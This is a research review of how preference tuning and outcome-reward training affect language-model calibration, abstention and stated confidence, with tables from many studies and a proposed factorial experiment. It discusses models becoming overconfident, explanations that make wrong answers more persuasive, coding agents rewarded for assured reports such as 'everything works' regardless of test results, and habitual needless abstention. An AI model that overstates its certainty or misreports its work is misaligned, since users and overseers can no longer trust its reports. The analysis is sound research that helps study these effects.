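Preference feedback and outcome rewards both replace the pretraining objective, in which each update lowers the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this objective is why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. If they are right, either kind of training can upset calibration just by dropping that objective. To find out which kind harms calibration more, an experiment has to swap one for the other and keep everything else the same. Most existing comparisons change several things at once.

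### Why predicting text tends to produce calibration

The argument is about sampling confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues measure by sampling 50 answers to each question. They count the model as right if its most common answer is right.

Suppose that on all questions with a confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its penalty with a simple adjustment. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by some factor e^τ and rescales. For questions with confidence c and accuracy a, this changes the average penalty by

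−aτ + ln(1 − c + c × e^τ)

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, here 0.10, so a slightly negative τ reduces the penalty. The best value, τ = −0.44, lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the penalty by 0.023 per question. If confidence already equals accuracy, no value of τ reduces the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its penalty.

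The theorem alone doesn't show that real models reach this point. Nakkiran and colleagues also need two claims that they support but do not fully prove. The first is that a pretrained model has probably already made any helpful adjustment it could easily learn. The second is that this particular adjustment is easy to learn, even though the model has to make it one token at a time.

Suppose a model answers a question either with "Paris" or with a sentence beginning "It's", and half of those sentences end in "Paris". To lower its confidence in Paris from 70% to 60%, it has to multiply the probability of opening with "Paris" by 0.64 and the probability of opening with "It's" by 0.82, then rescale both. This requires it to predict, before writing anything, how likely each opening is to lead to each answer. That prediction depends on the model's own tendencies and doesn't require information about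 which answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training small LoRA add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how often a Qwen2.5 model would give each answer. They used five model sizes and three answer styles on GSM8K. The combinations whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

The argument covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as pretraining, since both use the same penalty. But it applies only to questions that resemble the training data, and only if training stops before the penalty on new text starts to rise. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of responses may not meet these conditions, which could explain why Zhu and colleagues found worse calibration after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

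The argument gives no reason to expect calibration after PPO, DPO or RLVR, because a badly calibrated model can still earn the highest possible reward. It also doesn't imply that calibration must fail. DPO does minimise a logarithmic penalty, but *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that this penalty depends on how well the model predicts which of two answers won, so minimising it does not fit the probabilities of the answers themselves. A model could predict every judge's choice correctly and still be overconfident about the facts.

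### Three versions of Mistral-7B

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the models with further training were overconfident.

To separate the effects of the training stages, one study compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version with SFT, and a Zephyr version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is more informative than OpenAI's before-and-after comparison for GPT-4 because it shows that most of the calibration loss came after SFT. However, it covers only one line of models, and none of the three was trained with an outcome reward.

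*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the token probabilities of closely related Zephyr models on about 22,000 factual questions. The entropy of the first answer token fell from 3.15 after pretraining to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. Among answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, about 6% were wrong after pretraining and 17% after DPO. If this average were a calibrated confidence, at most 5% would be wrong.

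The SFT version's count of 13 such confident errors, against 186 for the pretrained model, is misleadingly low because it answered in full sentences, and less predictable words such as "official" lowered the average. With the threshold at 80%, it made 1,473 confident errors and the pretrained model made 1,341. These numbers are best treated as rough, because two of the paper's tables give different accuracies for the models on the same questions.

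### Reasoning as a confounding factor

Many comparisons of pretrained models with models trained on outcome rewards also change whether the model reasons before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that reasoning first can harm calibration even without further training. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the working, so it cannot make the adjustment needed for calibration at the first token.

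Pretrained models showed the predicted loss of calibration when they reasoned through mathematics problems, but they were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if the right answer appears in 30 of 50 samples and the other 20 contain scattered mistakes, the confidence is 60%, although the most common answer is right nearly every time.

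Sharpening would improve the calibration of such a model. If training raised the right answer's share from 60% to 90%, the gap would shrink from about 40 points to 10. Whether a correctness reward harms sampling confidence therefore depends partly on where the model starts. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, among the models with further training, those that reasoned were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

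Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO and found that SFT gave the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, half of which used datasets that neither method had trained on. But the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT models did not. Reasoning can itself worsen the calibration of token probabilities, because the answer token tends to copy the conclusion of the reasoning with near-certainty, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the training objective.

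### Three objectives on the same data

Xie and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways for 1,600 steps each, using the same 35,000 examples. Four of their seven test tasks require only a label, such as the topic of a news article, so they involve little extended reasoning. Confidence on these tasks is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels.

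The other three tasks are GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, with and without retrieved documents. After the model answers, the researchers ask it to say "Yes" or "No" to whether its answer is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. The training data also contained questions of this kind. The table gives averages over all seven tasks.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
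|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade calibration, which is true compared with SFT but not with the starting model. Both methods lowered ECE on all seven tasks, and GRPO left the average AUROC almost unchanged. DPO lowered the average AUROC, but the drop comes entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Without GSM8K, the average is 0.81 both before and after DPO. Only about 6% of the DPO model's answers on GSM8K were wrong, so its AUROC there depends on relatively few errors.

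They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and the results on the four label tasks are consistent with this. Average accuracy rose from 82% to 86% with GRPO and 87% with DPO, while confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, rose from 98% to 99%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, the gap between them narrowed.

The explanation does not hold for TriviaQA without documents. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 54%, but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and to 0.172 with DPO because the confidence itself changed. Xie and colleagues sorted the questions by confidence into ten equal groups, and the two middle groups show this change.

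| TriviaQA | Fifth group: accuracy | Fifth group: confidence | Sixth group: accuracy | Sixth group: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| After SFT | 44% | 46% | 64% | 64% |
| After GRPO | 44% | 1% | 67% | 96% |
| After DPO | 42% | 29% | 62% | 100% |

These results are what the two objectives should produce. If an answer has a 44% chance of being right and the model is asked whether it is right, replying "No" earns an average reward of 0.56 and replying "Yes" earns 0.44. The correctness reward therefore favours always replying "No" when the chance is below one half and "Yes" when it is above. The SFT penalty, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 44%. GRPO moved the point where the model switches from "No" to "Yes" close to one half, which explains the lower ECE and the rise in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87. It did not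 teach the model to express moderate confidence.

The lack of moderate confidence values makes it harder to control a model's behavior with a confidence threshold. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31%. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how often the model looked things up.

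The experiment provides limited evidence about the original cause of overconfidence. Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning, and its confidence was close to 100% on most label questions, so more GRPO had little room to make the overconfidence worse. Further GRPO or DPO did not remove it, but SFT largely did, which makes SFT a candidate for repairing a model's calibration after reinforcement learning.

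The other limitation is that the training data included no judge's preferences. GRPO used the usual pass-or-fail check. DPO used pairs of a correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one or, for answers to GSM8K and TriviaQA, a correct response and an empty string. These pairs do not reflect any preference for confident wording or disagreement among raters. Because both algorithms learned from correctness, the comparison cannot show whether human preferences harm calibration more than an outcome reward does.

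### Changing the source of feedback alone

Released models trained in both ways offer some indirect evidence. Huang and colleagues also tested successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose answers stayed about equally short. The entropy of the first token fell from 2.82 after SFT to 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after RLVR. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from 8% to 12% and then 13%.

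Both stages moved confidence in the same direction. The larger change after DPO does not show that preference feedback is more harmful, because RLVR started from a model whose probabilities were already more concentrated and used different data for a different length of time.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares the last two training stages of a related model, Tülu 3.1, on competition mathematics. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems within 16 attempts than the DPO version it started from, but fewer within 256. The outcome reward seems to have further narrowed the range of answers, although a wide range of answers is not the same as good calibration.

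In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test of the two kinds of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with PPO, using the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order and the same settings. In one run, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

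| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 4.3% |
| PPO with checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% | 29.9% |
| PPO with reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 34.3% |

The AIME columns give the share of 90 competition problems that the model solved at least once. With 32 attempts, the two runs scored the same, so there is no sign that the checker left the model with fewer ways to reach a right answer. But these figures do not measure how often a model repeats the same wrong answer, which makes sampling confidence misleading.

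Yin and colleagues did not measure calibration, stated confidence or abstention. A literature search found no study that varies the source of feedback in this way and also measures calibration. Wen and colleagues also replaced a judge's reward with true correctness under PPO, but they measured how often wrong answers misled people, not whether the model's confidence was accurate.

Yin and colleagues' results also show that such a test should cover more than mathematics. When they made the same swap on questions from many fields, the reward model raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 35.1% to 47.8%, a much larger difference than on mathematics. A judge may influence style, and perhaps expressed confidence, mainly when the prompts leave room for it. Developers usually use judges for open-ended prompts and checkers for problems with one answer, so the prompts could explain some of the difference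 between the two kinds of training in practice.

### What each mechanism predicts

Stated confidence is the measure most likely to differ between training with a reward model and training with a correctness reward, because a reward model can favour high confidence directly, while a correctness reward ignores any confidence stated after the answer. Yin and colleagues' design could test this if the training prompts also asked for a confidence score. Their reward model is well suited to the test because it belongs to a series in which Fein and colleagues found a penalty on hedging.

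Sampling confidence is less useful for telling the two apart, since a judge and a checker can both concentrate a model's answers.

In the table, "direct" means that an experiment applied this kind of training and measured this outcome. "Partial" means that the results conflict, or that the experiment changed something else or used a related measure. A dash means that the mechanism makes no prediction of its own.

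| Mechanism | Stated confidence | Sampling confidence | Abstention | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges favour answers that sound sure | Rises whether the answer is right or wrong (partial) | – | Falls if judges penalise "I don't know" (none found) | Falls towards 0.5 for stated confidence (partial) |
| Preference collapse turns a narrow majority into near-certainty | – | Rises, above accuracy if the majority is often wrong (partial) | Moves towards whichever reply judges prefer (none found) | Can hold if the order survives, but falls if confidences become equal (partial) |
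| A correctness reward makes guessing free | – | – | Falls (direct) | – |
| A correctness reward ignores confidence stated after the answer | Has no consistent direct push (direct) | – | – | Has no consistent direct push for stated confidence (direct) |
| A correctness reward sharpens the answers | – | Rises, which helps an underconfident model and harms an overconfident one (partial) | – | Can rise or fall, depending on when and how confidence is read (partial) |

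## Whether the harm adds up when both are used

Many current models go through both kinds of training, often preference tuning first and outcome rewards afterwards. The total harm to calibration need not equal the sum of the harms each would cause alone. When preference tuning comes first, outcome training starts from a model that may already be close to full confidence, or may rarely produce the responses from which it could learn caution.

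### Four ways the stages could combine

Suppose a model's average confidence is 5 points above its accuracy after SFT, and that preference tuning alone would widen this gap by 10 points and a correctness reward alone by 8. The table shows the gap, in points, expected under each possibility when preference tuning comes first.

| Possibility | After SFT | After preference tuning | After outcome rewards |
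|---|---|---|---|
| The harms add | 5 | 15 | 23 |
| Preference tuning leaves little room for more harm | 5 | 15 | Slightly above 15, such as 17 |
| Preference tuning makes later correction harder | 5 | 15 | Any value, but calibration training then narrows it less |
| Outcome rewards offset the harm | 5 | 15 | Below 15, such as 9 |

Successive checkpoints of one model can reveal an offset, because the calibration gap shrinks, but they aren't enough to distinguish harms that add up from a gap that has little room left to grow. A rise from 15 to 17 points indicates lack of room only if the correctness reward alone would have added more than 2 points, say 8. Finding that out requires training a second model without preference tuning.

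The choice of scale matters too. At the optimum of the usual objective, each stage multiplies the old probability of an answer by an exponential factor. If outcome training takes the preference-tuned model as its reference, the factors multiply:

P_final(y) = P_SFT(y) × exp(judge's reward / β₁) × exp(checker's reward / β₂) / Z

Suppose each stage multiplies the odds of the model's favourite answer by 5. The first stage raises the answer's probability from 60% to 88%, a gain of 28 percentage points, and the second raises it to 97%, a gain of only 9. The second stage therefore seems to do less harm when measured in percentage points, even though it has the same effect on the odds, because the probability has less room to rise.

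The formula also suggests which distortions should survive. If the judge rewards high stated confidence, that reward enters through the judge's factor. The checker's factor is the same whatever confidence is stated after a given answer, so outcome training should not correct the inflated confidence. Outcome training can offset the judge's distortion when the judge favours a persuasive wrong answer and the checker marks it wrong.

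In the Tülu 3 checkpoints that Huang and colleagues measured, both DPO and RLVR concentrated the model's token probabilities, but RLVR did so less. This result is equally consistent with the harms adding up and with DPO leaving little room for RLVR to do more. Their comparison of pretrained and finished models shows how large the total loss of calibration can be. On about 22,000 factual questions, ECE was 0.018 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.262 for Meta's finished Instruct version. Some of this difference comes from the chat format. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, the finished model made 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence as the pretrained one, but only 6 times as many when both received the same bare prompts.

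### Abstention in the Tülu 3 series

Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention at each stage of Tülu 3, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The table shows how often each model abstained on questions where it should have, averaged over their datasets, and its accuracy on answerable questions.

| Checkpoint | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
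| Pretrained | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO raised abstention by 10 points at both sizes. If judges penalised "I don't know" as they penalise hedging, abstention should have fallen. The judge for Tülu 3 also rated honesty and truthfulness, so it may not have penalised honest abstentions.

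RLVR then lowered abstention by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. A reward for guessing would be expected to lower abstention, and Kirichenko and colleagues call the result a surprising degradation. But the change is small for an evaluation that samples its answers at random and uses a language model to recognise abstentions, especially as that model agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention fell far more in the study's reasoning models, which learned by imitating traces and not directly from a correctness reward. It fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% for the DeepSeek version, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1.

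On one kind of question, the 8B model abstained much less after SFT, even before preference tuning. These questions lacked needed context, such as a request for a dog's dose of a drug that didn't give the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. The data seem to matter more than the order of stages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same pretrained model and went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. It abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, 15 points more than the finished Tülu model.

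The Olmo 3 family shows no sign of accumulating harm either. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examines the factual claims in longer answers from the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. After DPO, the model refused more often than after SFT but also made more claims that the evidence supported. RLVR then raised the share of supported claims. This measures factual precision, so the model could still have become more confident in its remaining errors.

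### Doubt in the wording and errors in the explanation

A model can abstain at the right times and still sound equally sure of everything it does say. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared how decisive each claim in an answer sounds with how consistently the model supports that claim in 20 further samples. A score of 1 means decisiveness and consistency match perfectly. The score averages over levels of consistency with equal weight, so a model that always sounds completely sure scores about 0.5.

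| Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B | No request to express uncertainty | Best of several prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| After SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| After RLVR | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that the match improves with each stage of Tülu 3's training, and they suggest that reinforcement learning helps models follow requests to express uncertainty. The improvement is slight, and it depends on choosing the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the scores. During RLVR, the score rose on four of the ten datasets and fell on five, including two sets of factual questions, PopQA and SimpleQA. When the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty, the score dropped most during SFT and changed little in the two later stages.

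Persuasive errors give the clearest sign of an offset. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate answers, once from the answer alone and once with its explanation. The most useful cases are wrong answers that a rater accepted at first, because a good explanation should expose the mistake. The table shows how often raters rejected these answers after reading the explanation.

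| Model and questions | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 63% | 60% | 61% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MMLU | 29% | 30% | 32% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 49% | 43% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 7B, GSM8K | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MATH500 | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 42% | 40% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU-Pro | 58% | 51% | 58% |
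| Average | 55% | 52% | 55% |

DPO made these errors harder to spot in six of eight cases, and the final stage, which used outcome rewards in both families, made them easier to spot in six of eight. On average, the final stage reversed the effect of DPO, but not for wrong answers that raters had already rejected without seeing an explanation. Raters upheld 90% of those rejections after reading explanations from the SFT stage, but only 86% after reading explanations from the DPO stage or the final stage.

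Zhu, Truong and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes every response more fluent and so removes cues that an answer is wrong. Part of the drop may also have occurred because DPO raised Tülu 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K from 66% to 82%, so its remaining errors were probably on harder questions. Harder questions would not explain the later recovery, because accuracy rose again then. An offset is also consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that models trained with a reward for true correctness misled people far less than models trained with a judge's reward. However, each benchmark supplied only 200 questions, and the raters were language models whose agreement with 19 students was moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

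### When abstention is a habit

Less abstention is not always a loss. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it on 35% of the questions and their accuracy fell by 20 points. They chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" nearly as often when it replaced "Unknown". One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

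Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing between true and false gives 50%. If the models knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about one third. Much of the abstention may therefore have reflected real doubt, along with a habit of choosing the cautious option.

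Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the habit. Ling and colleagues tracked the probability of "Unknown" through the layers of three versions of Olmo 3 7B. Adding "Unknown" as an option raised that probability most in the SFT version, less in the pretrained version, and least in a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They did not test DPO, and their reinforcement learning model had never been through SFT, so the comparison can't show whether outcome rewards remove the habit once a model has it. The comparison still affects how to interpret the small fall in abstention after RLVR. A complete test would count both needless abstentions on answerable questions and failures to abstain on unanswerable ones.

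### Why a narrow range of confidence is hard to widen

The formula for the combined optimum gives the same result whichever stage comes first, but the order matters in actual training because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model samples. Wang and colleagues use "confidence prior" to mean the spread of confidence values that a model states before a given stage of reinforcement learning. In the three models they sampled, values below 0.5 were rare. A model that almost never states 30% confidence has few chances to learn when 30% would be right, even if the reward favours that answer.

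Suppose the reward includes a Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for stating confidence cᵢ is

uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)²

As before, the average push on the score behind that value is πᵢ × (uᵢ − J), where πᵢ is the probability of stating it and J is the average reward over all values. Let Δ be the difference between the best and the worst uᵢ. It is at most 1, because confidences lie between 0 and 1. The average J lies somewhere between the best and the worst, so uᵢ and J differ by at most Δ, and

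|push on value i| ≤ πᵢ × Δ

A rare value therefore receives a weak push however high its reward. The dominant value is also hard to displace. If its probability is 1 − ε, it has nearly all the weight in the average reward J, so its reward differs from J by at most εΔ. The other values together have probability ε and receive pushes of at most εΔ in total, so all the pushes combined can't exceed 2εΔ.

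Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 98% of the time and 30% confidence the other 2%. The rewards for the two statements differ by (0.95 − 0.30)², or about 0.42, so the push towards 30% is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.42, or about 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as strong. When the model states 30% only 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight responses contain no statement of 30%.

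The bound limits how fast the model learns, but it does not prove that the model is stuck, since each increase in the rare value's probability makes the next push larger. Wang and colleagues' experiments support this more moderate reading. They trained Qwen3-8B for 160 steps with a reward for correctness and a Brier penalty. On eight sets of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82, so the model learned a good deal. But three confidence values still made up about 68% of its statements. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. When Wang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to widen the range of confidence values (CalibSFT), the same reward brought ECE down to 0.09.

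Wang and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results don't show whether it created the narrow range. Leng and colleagues' results suggest that preference tuning is not necessary for a narrow range, since their Llama model already stated about 94% confidence on average after SFT, and ordinary PPO raised this only to 95%.

Preference tuning could still narrow the range of confidence values a model states. In the earlier example, a reward-model bonus of 0.5 for high confidence cut the share of wrong answers given with low confidence from 60% to 1%. If there are only two confidence values and π is that share, the gradient that shifts probability between them is proportional to π(1 − π), which falls from 0.24 to 0.01. A later calibration reward would then start with about one twenty-fourth of its former effect on those answers. This is the most plausible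 way for preference tuning to make later correction harder. As a first check, researchers could prompt each public checkpoint of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 for its confidence and see at which stage the low values disappear, which would require no training.

### One more round of correctness training

Wang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already fully trained, and gave it further RLVR with a reward for correctness alone. On average, its ECE fell on mathematics and rose elsewhere. The table breaks these averages down by dataset. The last column again estimates average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy, and the AIME row averages three years of the competition.

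| Qwen3-8B, before → after RLVR | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Eval | 61% → 70% | 0.34 → 0.26 | 95% → 96% |
| MATH-500 | 85% → 90% | 0.13 → 0.08 | 98% → 98% |
| MinervaMath | 48% → 53% | 0.48 → 0.44 | 95% → 96% |
| OlympiadBench | 61% → 61% | 0.33 → 0.35 | 95% → 96% |
| GSM8K | 94% → 95% | 0.03 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 42% → 48% | 0.48 → 0.45 | 90% → 94% |
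| HotpotQA | 65% → 65% | 0.32 → 0.32 | 97% → 97% |
| TriviaQA | 55% → 55% | 0.37 → 0.41 | 92% → 96% |
| PopQA | 21% → 21% | 0.64 → 0.72 | 85% → 93% |
| WebQuestions | 22% → 26% | 0.72 → 0.70 | 94% → 96% |
| LiveBench reasoning | 53% → 29% | 0.41 → 0.65 | 93% → 94% |

ECE fell on seven of the eight mathematics sets. The exception is OlympiadBench, where accuracy did not rise. Outside mathematics, about two thirds of the increase in ECE comes from LiveBench, where the model's accuracy nearly halved while its confidence stayed the same. Without LiveBench, average ECE outside mathematics rises only from 0.48 to 0.50. PopQA is a clearer case of growing overconfidence, because confidence rose by 8 points with hardly any gain in accuracy.

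Confidence tended to rise most where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it had started at 97% or 98%, as expected if confidence near 100% has little room to rise. Additional harm is therefore hard to detect in a finished model, since a model that is already nearly certain of everything can't become much more overconfident.

Other measures of confidence can change more. When Li and colleagues applied GRPO to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, its confidence before reasoning became misleading, but its confidence after reasoning became more useful for choosing among solutions. They therefore argue against treating calibration as a single property of a model. Outcome training after instruction tuning can add harm on one measure while undoing it on another.

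### A judge and a checker in the same reward

The two sources of feedback need not come in separate stages. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning already mixes prompts that a program checks with prompts that a language model scores. A developer can also add both scores for the same response:

reward = correctness + w × judge's score

With the original GRPO, a small weight w does not limit the judge's influence on questions where all eight responses in a group are wrong. Correctness is equal for all of them, so only the judge's score can produce a learning signal. Suppose the judge gives 0.6 to the four responses that sound confident and 0.5 to the four that hedge. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels w and turns this small difference into an advantage of +1 for the confident responses and −1 for the hedged ones. These are the same advantages that right and wrong answers get in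 a group where half the responses pass.

On questions the model can't solve, such training would teach it to sound sure as strongly as it teaches correctness on other questions. The same would happen in groups where every response is right, though sounding sure does less harm there. One protection is to discard groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong, as Wang and colleagues did in several training runs. Another is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small w keeps the judge's influence small.

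Agents that write code and then describe their work raise a related problem. Tests can check the program, while a judge rates the report for clarity and helpfulness. Because the agent writes the report after the program, the test result is the same whether it writes "everything works" or "I could not test the import function". On average, the tests therefore push the agent toward neither statement, for the same reason as with a confidence stated after an answer. If the judge prefers assured reports without caveats and does not compare them with the test results, only that preference shapes how the agent describes its doubts. Better tests would improve the program without making the report more honest. Both arguments are predictions from how these algorithms assign reward, and still have to be tested in an experiment that measures calibration.

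### The experiment that would settle the question

Comparing finished models can't show whether the harm adds up, because they differ in far more than their feedback. In the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, and the finished 8B Tülu 3 model on 51%. These results can't show how much preference feedback or outcome rewards contributed to the 18-point gap.

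A factorial experiment would train models with neither kind of feedback, with each kind alone and with both, all from the same SFT checkpoint. For Tülu 3, three of the four models already exist:

| | No outcome rewards | Outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | SFT checkpoint | Missing from the tested series |
| Preference tuning | DPO checkpoint | Final model |

Applying Tülu 3's RLVR directly to the SFT checkpoint would fill the empty cell. Researchers could then compute

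interaction = (both − preference tuning only) − (outcome rewards only − neither)

A result of zero means that the harms add. In the opening example, a final gap of 17 points gives (17 − 15) − (13 − 5) = −6, which would mean that preference tuning removed 6 of the 8 points of harm that the correctness reward does alone. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, researchers should repeat the calculation with confidence expressed as odds.

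A stricter version would use the same prompts and the same algorithm for both kinds of feedback, as Yin and colleagues did for single stages. It would need three additions:

- **Repeated stages.** Some models should go through two rounds with the judge or two with the checker. Otherwise, an effect of longer training could look like an effect of combining the two sources.
- **Reversed order.** Other models should meet the checker first, because the range of responses that one stage leaves behind limits what the next can learn.
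- **A common repair.** Every model should finish with the same short training on a calibration reward. If the preference-tuned models improve less, preference tuning has made correction harder.

The tests should cover stated confidence and sampling confidence, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Each combination needs several training runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated some of their training with three random seeds, AUROC varied with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.007. With a standard deviation of 0.005, three runs per combination would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.006, small enough to detect an interaction of 0.02.

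## Remedies that change the reward

Developers can change the reward to encourage accurate confidence. In preference training, they try to remove or reverse the reward model's bonus for sounding sure, while in training with outcome rewards, they add a term that depends on the model's stated confidence. A remedy designed for one kind of training can work in the other only if the same fault is present there and the information the remedy needs is available.

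### Correcting the reward model

PPO-M, a method from Leng and colleagues, corrects the reward model before the language model trains against it. The training data are ordinary pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Each answer appears once with a random high confidence score and once with a random low one. The reward model R then trains to minimise

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

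where σ turns a difference between two scores into the probability that the first one wins. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. A version for DPO adds these two comparisons to the usual DPO loss, using the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

PPO-M needs no correctness labels because it treats the answer raters chose as correct. If they chose a persuasive wrong answer, the reward model is trained to favour high confidence in it.

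Even with perfect raters, the loss does not train a model to state 60% confidence. If raters choose answers of some type 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward model gives high confidence on those answers a reward ln(0.6/0.4) higher than low confidence. PPO then multiplies the odds of high confidence by 1.5^(1/β), as in the earlier calculation for a narrow majority of raters. With a small β, the model states high confidence on almost all of these answers.

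PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. It first removes the stated confidence from the response, so the reward model cannot favour a high number. If r is the score of the remaining text, m a running average of such scores and c the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

When the average score is 1, an answer given with no confidence earns a reward of 1, whether it scores 3 or 0. With full confidence, the answer that scores 3 earns 5 and the answer that scores 0 earns −1.

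The table averages results on six datasets where the models answered without reasoning first. In the first row, the training prompts asked for confidence but the reward model was unchanged.

| Training | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B ECE | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with requests for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 55% | 0.41 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 56% | 0.33 |
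| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 55% | 0.35 |
| DPO | – | – | 56% | 0.40 |
| More DPO on the calibration pairs, without scores | – | – | 56% | 0.32 |
| Calibrated DPO | – | – | 56% | 0.26 |

Both PPO methods reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy, and Llama scored about as well on two tests of general conversation as it did after ordinary PPO. But the models mostly became less confident about everything. Llama's average confidence, estimated from accuracy and ECE, fell from nearly 100% to 92% with PPO-M and 87% with PPO-C, while AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed between 0.51 and 0.56 for both models and both methods. Calibrated DPO improved this separation more, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.55 for the original DPO model. About half of its reduction in ECE also appeared when Leng and colleagues trained the model further with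 ordinary DPO on the same answers, so only the other half can be attributed to the new loss.

### Why one of these remedies could carry over

Correcting a reward model cannot help a model whose reward comes only from a checker. A checker gives no extra reward for stated confidence, so any overconfidence in that model has other causes.

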